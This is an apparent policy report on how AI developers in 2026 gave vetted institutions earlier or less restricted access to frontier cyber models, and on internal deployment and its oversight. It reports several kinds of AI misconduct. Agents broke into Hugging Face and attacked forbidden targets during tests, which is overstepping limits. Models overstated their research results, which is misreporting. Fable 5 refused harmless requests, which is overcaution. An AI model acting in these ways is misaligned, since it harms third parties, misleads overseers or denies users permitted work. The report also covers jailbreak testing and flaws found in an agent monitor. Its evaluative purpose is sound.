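A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it and for what. A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" doesn't show whether the sender wants to fix the flaws or exploit them, as OpenAI pointed out in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A filter that checks only the request will therefore let some attackers through or turn some defenders away. Checking who is asking eases that trade-off, which helps explain why the institutional tier of 2026 developed mainly around cybersecurity.

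A developer can create a separate tier for vetted institutions by withholding a model from the public, or by selling one model in two versions with different safeguards. Anthropic did the first in April 2026 and the second in June. OpenAI has mostly varied the safeguards, but it also trains special models for security work.

### Anthropic: from a withheld model to two versions

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, so it wanted the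 organisations behind critical software to search their own code before then.

Anthropic's 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose the participants, although maintainers of open-source software could apply. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model, according to LLM Stats, a site that tracks AI models.

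On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic worked with the US government on the expansion and declined to name the new members, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

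A week later, Anthropic replaced the withheld model with Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users. Both are the same underlying model. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request to Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Glasswing members could use Mythos 5, which has no cyber block. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of life scientists a version with the cyber block but without the biology and chemistry blocks. Vetting therefore exempts users only from the restrictions in their own field.

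Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both versions, less than half of what Mythos Preview had cost.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, it announced that its new safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic achieved this partly by blocking very broadly, and admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

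Anthropic has continued to offer one model to the public and another to vetted partners, apart from an interruption in June, when the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models. In September it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It did the same with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 for input and $40 for output, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April, so price does not separate the two groups.

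### OpenAI: levels of trust and special cyber models

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Automated monitors checked for suspicious cyber activity, and security professionals could verify their identity and purpose to get fewer interruptions. Researchers who needed a more capable or permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to defensive teams.

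OpenAI named 17 participating organisations that April in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Eight were banks or investment firms, including Citi and BlackRock, and most of the others were security or technology companies. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first model made for security work, to the American and British government bodies that test AI.

In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider security programme with three levels. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, lists them as ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for verified defenders, and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. In August, OpenAI reorganised the vetted levels into two:

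- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that screen cyber requests.
- Daybreak Red gives approved users models trained for security work, at first GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI needs both because a model can refuse a request even when no filter stops it. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

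A few days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, because safety tests showed hacking abilities at the "critical" level, the highest cyber rating in the company's safety framework. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance (The Indian Express, *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*). The pause lasted about a month (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

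On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT subscribers and API users over the following days. The rating had delayed everyone's access by weeks, but institutions got Astra only days before the public. The public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code, but OpenAI says it refuses to write even proof-of-concept exploits.

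OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a Critical rating and released it to the public in mid-November. It published its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November.

Between the two Astra releases, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for authorised vulnerability research. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model went first to a select group within the Daybreak Red access level, with the rest of that level to follow over several weeks. OpenAI says the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but the security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. Google also gave defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

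### Who gets in, and who decides

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the programme had only loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful models for vetted security teams. All three levels of the programme now include the Mythos models, but each level permits different uses of them. The table is current as of December 2026.

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Who decides |
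|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Anthropic, usually within two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Anthropic, in two weeks or more |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Testing power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure | Anthropic, with the US government |
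| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with general models | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced research and authorised attacks with cyber models | OpenAI |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a passport or similar document and describe their work, and they may also have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of recent work. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. Neither company has published a total for its current programme, so the best available count for Anthropic is the 200 organisations in Glasswing in June.

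An organisation can also benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Since August, Anthropic's enterprise customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns flaws and suggested fixes. Customers can't ask the model for an exploit. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can share the model's results more widely than the model itself because the main danger comes from direct access, which lets an attacker steer the model.

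OpenAI has a similar arrangement with 16 security and consulting firms, including IBM, Accenture and Cloudflare. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the firms use the restricted models on their customers' behalf but can't pass on access. A hospital could benefit from a frontier cyber model this way, but only through the services its supplier chose to offer.

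### How long the institutional lead lasted

Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and that is a fair measure of how long the public waited for similar capability in most kinds of work. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview in most cases. Some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was closer to three months.

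For security work the wait was much longer, and it depended on the user.

| Use of a Mythos-class model | When it became available | Wait from 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Most work, by anyone | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Scanning one's own code, by enterprise customers | 21 August | 4½ months |
| Defensive work, by approved individuals | 6 October | 6 months |
| Writing exploits, by unvetted users | Not by early December | 8 months so far |

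These waits apply only to Anthropic's models, and competitors were catching up. In May, the UK AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven. Daybreak Blue was offering Sol to approved defenders by 10 August, so a defender whom Anthropic had turned away could get a comparable model from OpenAI within three months of the institute's test.

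Unvetted users, including criminals, could also use the open-weight GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing. Glasswing's members had less than five months before a model roughly comparable at that skill was available to everyone.

### How wide it was

Comparing two versions of one model shows how much of the gap comes from permission. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes such a test, in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 plan and carry out ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Anthropic repeated the test with the safeguards for different levels of access.

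- Without vetting, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
- With Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded.
- With Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model succeeded in 34.

With Red Team Access, Opus 5.5 scores 68%, practically the same as the 67.6% it scores without safeguards. The more powerful Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the same benchmark. Moving from ordinary access to Red Team Access on Opus 5.5 therefore adds 68 percentage points, and switching to Mythos 5.2 adds about eight more. Most of the institutional advantage in this field comes from permission to use abilities that the public's model already has.

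Defense Access's four successes out of 50 and OpenAI's 2.0% for Daybreak Blue show that a vetted defender can be almost as restricted as the public when the job requires a working attack. These results don't mean that either is nearly useless, because they measure only attacks. Defense Access, for example, also allows work such as studying malware.

OpenAI's figures also show that a special cyber model isn't always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, but Sol did best on a harder benchmark under the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also did better in an exercise in finding and reporting flaws, possibly because the cyber model sometimes wrote shorter reports.

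Outside the restricted fields, the two versions perform almost equally. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such differences to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. A separate Mythos score is unnecessary for software engineering, business workflows, computer use and office work.

In April, by contrast, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for every purpose. On the 2026 problems of the USAMO, an American mathematics olympiad, LLM Stats lists 97.6% for Mythos Preview and 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's ordinary customers were therefore far behind its partners even in a subject that posed no danger, though the public could get nearly the same performance from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2%. When a company withholds a whole model to restrict one skill, its own customers fall far behind unless they can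 use a competitor's model.

Biology is the other field in which the public clearly has less access. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the block with Fable 5, partly because Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

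Restricted access could greatly hinder honest researchers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own protein designers' work about tenfold, while Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. By November, Anthropic had opened a Life Sciences Verification Program through which researchers can apply for access to the full abilities.

### Do defenders need to go first?

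The argument for early access is that the same skill at finding flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them, so it matters who gets it first. If equally capable models will soon be cheap and available without safeguards, attackers won't be able to use the flaws that defenders have already fixed. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and hoped that acting early could give defenders a permanent advantage.

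Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of these have been rated critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from only 33 reports, as ETV Bharat notes in *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic therefore considers it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

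Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. The number of flaws found doesn't show how many were fixed before attackers had similar tools. There is good evidence that early access helps institutions find flaws faster, but much weaker evidence that it prevents attacks.

Critics also object to who makes the choice. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and security vendors rushing to get frontier models into their products. A vendor left out of Glasswing had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were included from the start. Axios adds that selective access lets the AI companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

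Anthropic has had published criteria for access since October, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. This makes decisions less arbitrary, but the company still makes them and can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large security projects of this kind.

The objection about small and foreign institutions was strongest at first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, described the original scheme as limited to a few major technology companies. The June expansion extended to power, water and healthcare, but favoured organisations whose failure would affect huge numbers of people. It covered countries friendly to the United States, such as Japan, Germany and India, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's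 *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

Anthropic agreed that this was too few. It wrote in June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced cyber tools, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them. It has since opened Defense Access to individuals and announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. These steps resolve much of the objection for defensive work. They don't help an independent researcher who needs to write exploits, since Anthropic gives Red Team Access only to organisations. And a foreign grid operator that wants Specialized Access has to pass a review involving the US government.

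The most common complaint is that the restrictions stop honest work. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards intervene in under 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security or biology. The share could be far higher for security researchers. Early testers suspected that the cyber block was broader than the company's description implied, according to longform.social.

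Both companies accept the complaint and treat the problem as temporary. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic's public models block most cyber work to limit misuse, and that the company is trying to reduce false alarms for people writing secure code. OpenAI reports faster progress for its approved users. GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of advanced requests, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

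A model that refuses less may itself go beyond what its user has authorised, and vetting the user can't remove that danger. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that surrounds a hard assignment with easy but forbidden targets. Riley reports that, without special instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked a forbidden target in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked one.

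## Do developers keep their best systems for themselves?

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before the organisations in Project Glasswing did. They had been using it for about a month by the time the company published its test results, according to Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Some wait is unavoidable, because a developer has to test a model before selling it. The forecast that developers will keep the decisive systems can come true only if the wait grows or companies stop selling their best models altogether.

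They could also do something in between, keeping a large model for their own researchers and selling a smaller one distilled from it. Customers would still see a new product every few months, so outsiders could easily miss that the larger model never went on sale.

### Reasons to keep a model and reasons to sell it

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. The table shows how many interviews each reason came up in.

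| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the model would help competitors | Keeping it | 12 |
| Computing power is scarce | Keeping it | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Keeping it | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Releasing it | 10 |
| Governments would intervene | Releasing it | 7 |
| Some companies' culture or business model favours openness | Releasing it | 6 |
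| Customers know uses that the developer doesn't | Releasing it | 4 |
| Secrets leak anyway | Releasing it | 3 |

Stix and colleagues had already argued that a model able to do AI research is worth more to its developer than to almost any customer. One interviewee, a former employee of a frontier company, roughly estimated that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a customer would have to pay ten times what the model costs to run before selling became the better choice. But the ratio can't hold for every chip, because a company will run its most promising experiments first, and at some point another experiment will be worth less than what another customer would pay. A shortage of chips is therefore a better reason to limit sales than to stop them.

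Distillation by competitors is a more direct threat. One interviewee, a PhD student, expected companies to keep their largest models to themselves for this reason and sell only cheaper models distilled from them.

A company may also hold back a model because the model is dangerous. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Outsiders have trouble judging such decisions because a company that wanted to protect its lead could give the same explanation.

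Developers release their best models mainly for money. A start-up founder told the interviewers that people overestimate how likely developers are to keep models secret. The founder said that "holding a model back is expensive" and that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year from investors who want to see revenue grow. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion. The company now depends less on this year's sales, but it also has new shareholders who expect sales to rise.

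Competition from rivals that sell similar models adds to the pressure to release, as does prestige. Some interviewees expected insiders to leak milestones or boast about them, and a famous model presumably helps a company recruit. An employee of a frontier company thought developers would gain more by trading with the rest of the world than by trying to automate everything themselves, because they know so little about fields other than AI.

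### What 25 interviews can show

Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, including three who thought it would vary by company. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure: 17 of 25 expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. That claim is broader because it includes government use and a gradual trend.

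Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and others through recommendations, so the 20 weren't a random sample. People who accept such an invitation have probably thought about secret AI research more than most of their colleagues have. Even with a random sample of 20, the 95% confidence interval for "half" would run from 27% to 73%. The classification is also uncertain because Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories used for the count.

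The study can't be used to estimate what share of AI researchers expects secrecy. Its list of reasons is more useful than its percentages. The study shows that people inside the companies took the possibility of secrecy seriously before Mythos Preview existed, and which considerations they found persuasive.

### How long models have waited

Buck gives two examples of long delays before release. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It also had an early form of o1, codenamed Q*, by November 2023 but didn't release o1 until September 2024, ten months later. Those ten months probably include a good deal of ordinary development, because Q* was a research project, whereas GPT-4 had already finished its main training when its seven months began.

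In spring 2026, Buck thought that competition had since made companies release models fairly soon after finishing and testing them. He guessed that joining a frontier company would teach him about as much as seeing all semi-public information from two and a half months in the future, and the company staff he asked gave similar estimates. He was estimating how much more insiders know that is useful for AI safety, not how far ahead their models are.

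The record up to that summer mostly supports him. A month of internal use, plus the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, comes to about three months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) lists three other recent models that their developers seem to have used before release: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's staff used several versions of Opus 4.6 during its training, and more staff did so over time. This leaves no natural starting date for measuring a delay, so two people can honestly give different figures for the same model.

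The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three newer examples from METR's assessment of Anthropic. These unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. The codenames don't show which of them, if any, later became products. If one became Fable 5.2, which went on sale in November, customers waited at most about four months for it. METR also found a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

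### What unreleased models did in the autumn of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

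Anthropic's internal models produced comparable results. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that on 16 October one of these models found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis for decades to argue that many problems are hard. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model had found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

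These results show that the companies had very capable models before the public could use them, but not how many months ahead those models were. Measuring that would require giving the same problems to the best public model, with the same prompts and computing budget. OpenAI released its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, ten days after Anthropic's model found the key step. Because their private models solved the same famous problem in the same month, the two companies are probably close in capability, which limits how long either can withhold its best model.

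People outside the developer can also have access to an unreleased model. In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove a long-standing conjecture in quantum computing, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

The public got the mathematical results of models it couldn't use, but it may stop getting results in fields where they are dangerous. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the results, including a new attack. The attack doesn't break current US standards. But both companies have since restricted access to other findings about cryptography, and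 the US National Security Agency has reportedly asked them to pause such research. Outsiders can't use unpublished findings to judge what a model can do.

### Anthropic pauses its releases

On the same day, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, and that it has moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), links the pause to better filters against misuse.

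The pause in releases has no fixed end, and each week of it makes the public wait a week longer for any finished model that Anthropic's staff can use. The 14-day rule delays only one internal use, by two weeks. If nothing else had changed, the insiders' lead would have grown.

However, Anthropic has also postponed training a new model and fully deploying a frontier model internally, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The training delay holds up insiders as well as customers. A company that withheld models only to get ahead in research would have little reason to take either step, so both support Anthropic's explanation that it is acting for safety. But the steps are small. Amodei himself has recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, and UNN attributes Anthropic's shorter delay to pressure from competitors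 and investors.

The pause is the clearest case so far of a leading developer saying publicly that it will not sell its new frontier models for now. But it had lasted less than a week by 5 December, and one company's temporary decision is weak evidence about the next ten years.

### When the same delay means a bigger gap

The same delay leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's models used to gain 15.5 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the trend is split at Opus 4.5, they have gained 28.8 points a year since. A three-month delay would have left customers about 4 points behind the company at the old rate, and would leave them about 7 points behind at the new one. Anthropic would have to cut the delay to seven weeks to bring the gap back to 4 points.

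The newer rate is uncertain because it depends mostly on a few models. If the split comes one model later, at Opus 4.6, the new trend is 67 points a year.

The gap could widen much further if a company's internal AI system speeds up the work on its successor. Advocates of giving outside researchers better access illustrate this with figures for February 2029 from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In those figures, AI makes software research inside the leading company 84 times faster. Researchers whose AI is three months older work nine times faster than without AI, and those whose AI is six months older work 3.3 times faster. The advocates expect these figures to overstate the difference, because outsiders would mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software research.

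Competition may also weaken at that point. Buck thinks companies release quickly because their rivals are close behind. A company that used its AI to pull clearly ahead would face less pressure to release, so its delays could lengthen at a time when each month of delay would hurt everyone else more.

### How fast is progress inside Anthropic?

METR's assessment is the best evidence on whether this has begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

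METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

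Someone who relied on public scores alone would have slightly underestimated the acceleration. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that were still unreleased, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Mowshowitz adds that the public scores alone fit one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise normal progress, but the internal models' scores do not.

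When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. One explanation is that the scores understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup didn't come from expanding its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone. Employees gave a much more dramatic picture in informal polls, where they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and one person's faster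 work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised a similar doubt in April about an earlier figure. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical employees had no AI but each did four hours of work per hour. The post called a gain that large very unlikely.

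The twofold estimate has its own weaknesses. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress in the years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as it learned more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has acknowledged that the company's redactions make the reasoning hard to check.

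Epoch AI found contrary evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the method.

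The two findings are compatible, because METR estimated how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers and Epoch tested whether AI can replace them. Epoch also used released models, so an internal model might have done better. Still, the findings suggest that in late 2026 AI made a leading company noticeably faster, but the company still depended on human researchers. As long as it does, its methods can reach competitors when those researchers change jobs, which makes an internal lead harder to keep. METR saw some signs that models would soon make larger contributions on their own.

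### What outsiders can see

When a company sells a model, customers, journalists and competitors quickly find out what it can do. They get no such information about a model the company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared four of the main laws and bills on frontier AI and found that they differ greatly in how far they try to fill this gap.

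| Rule | Does it cover internal use? | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with quarterly summaries of the risks | Key terms such as "extensively" have no definition, and nobody independently verifies the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in similar terms | Developers must register themselves but not their internal models, and whistleblowers get no protection |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, with an exemption for research | Developers decide which changes to a model are large enough to require a new assessment |
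| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill | Enforcement begins only at external release | Officials can demand code and weights but must already know which company to ask |

The European exemption matters most for who is ahead. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. This could plausibly include a model that writes code for its successor, the use that would most quickly widen the gap between developers and everyone else. Pistillo considers it an open question how far the act covers internal use at all.

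Even rules that clearly apply let companies decide much of what they disclose. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a developer must reveal about its internal models. They propose that developers disclose, among other things, the models' scores on a few benchmarks, how long the models work without human steering, roughly how many employees can use them, and their share of the company's internal AI use. Developers would report scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Regulators and trusted outside organisations would see the sensitive details, and the public would get summaries.

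The benchmark scores would be especially useful because anyone could then measure how far public models lag behind internal ones, as Epoch AI does for open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues concede that if a company reports shifting computing power towards internal use, its competitors could take alarm and do the same.

Voluntary reports have been a poor substitute so far. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR judged that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July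 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could make these judgments because Anthropic had shown it private data, and such access is becoming more regular. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the 11-week assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential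 information and ask for delays.

Evaluators inside a company can find problems that no published document would reveal. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. These arrangements give at most a few dozen people a direct view of the gap, and everyone else has to rely on their conclusions, as readers of METR's November report already do.

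### Giving outside researchers the same models

Some AI safety researchers want to go further and give selected outsiders, including safety researchers and auditors, access to models as soon as company staff get them. Much of the work on AI safety happens outside the companies, and the proposal's supporters fear that it will fall behind if insiders do their research with much better AI.

The advocates mainly want to use the model to speed up their own research, whereas evaluators need to study the model itself and may want a version without safeguards or a view of its internal workings. Defenders of computer networks can already apply for fewer restrictions on cyber work, but in mid-2026 researchers knew of no equivalent programme for AI research. Some reported that Fable 5 refused harmless requests, including work on training toy models.

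Companies have good reasons to hesitate. Every additional user increases the risk that a model or trade secret will leak, and someone has to decide who counts as a safety researcher. The advocates reply that companies already have to guard against leaks by their own employees, and that careful security could keep the additional risk small if there were one approved outsider for every five employees with access. But outside organisations might not get access just by improving their security. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members because they maintained critical software, not because they were the most secure applicants, and the US government may also want to influence who gets access.

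The case for equal access is strongest for organisations that check companies' safety claims, because they can't check them properly with a model several months older than the one the claims are about. The case is weaker for groups that could do their work nearly as well with an ordinary model.

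## Can governments decide who gets access?

Outside researchers who want a new model early have to persuade its developer. Governments have stronger means, and in 2026 the United States began to use them. "Government control" of a model can refer to any of four powers:

- seeing it before other outsiders do
- delaying its release
- choosing who may use it
- using it with fewer restrictions than other customers accept

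A government can test AI models before release without having the power to require it. Britain's AI Security Institute does so, but only because developers agree to it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*).

### The executive order of 2 June

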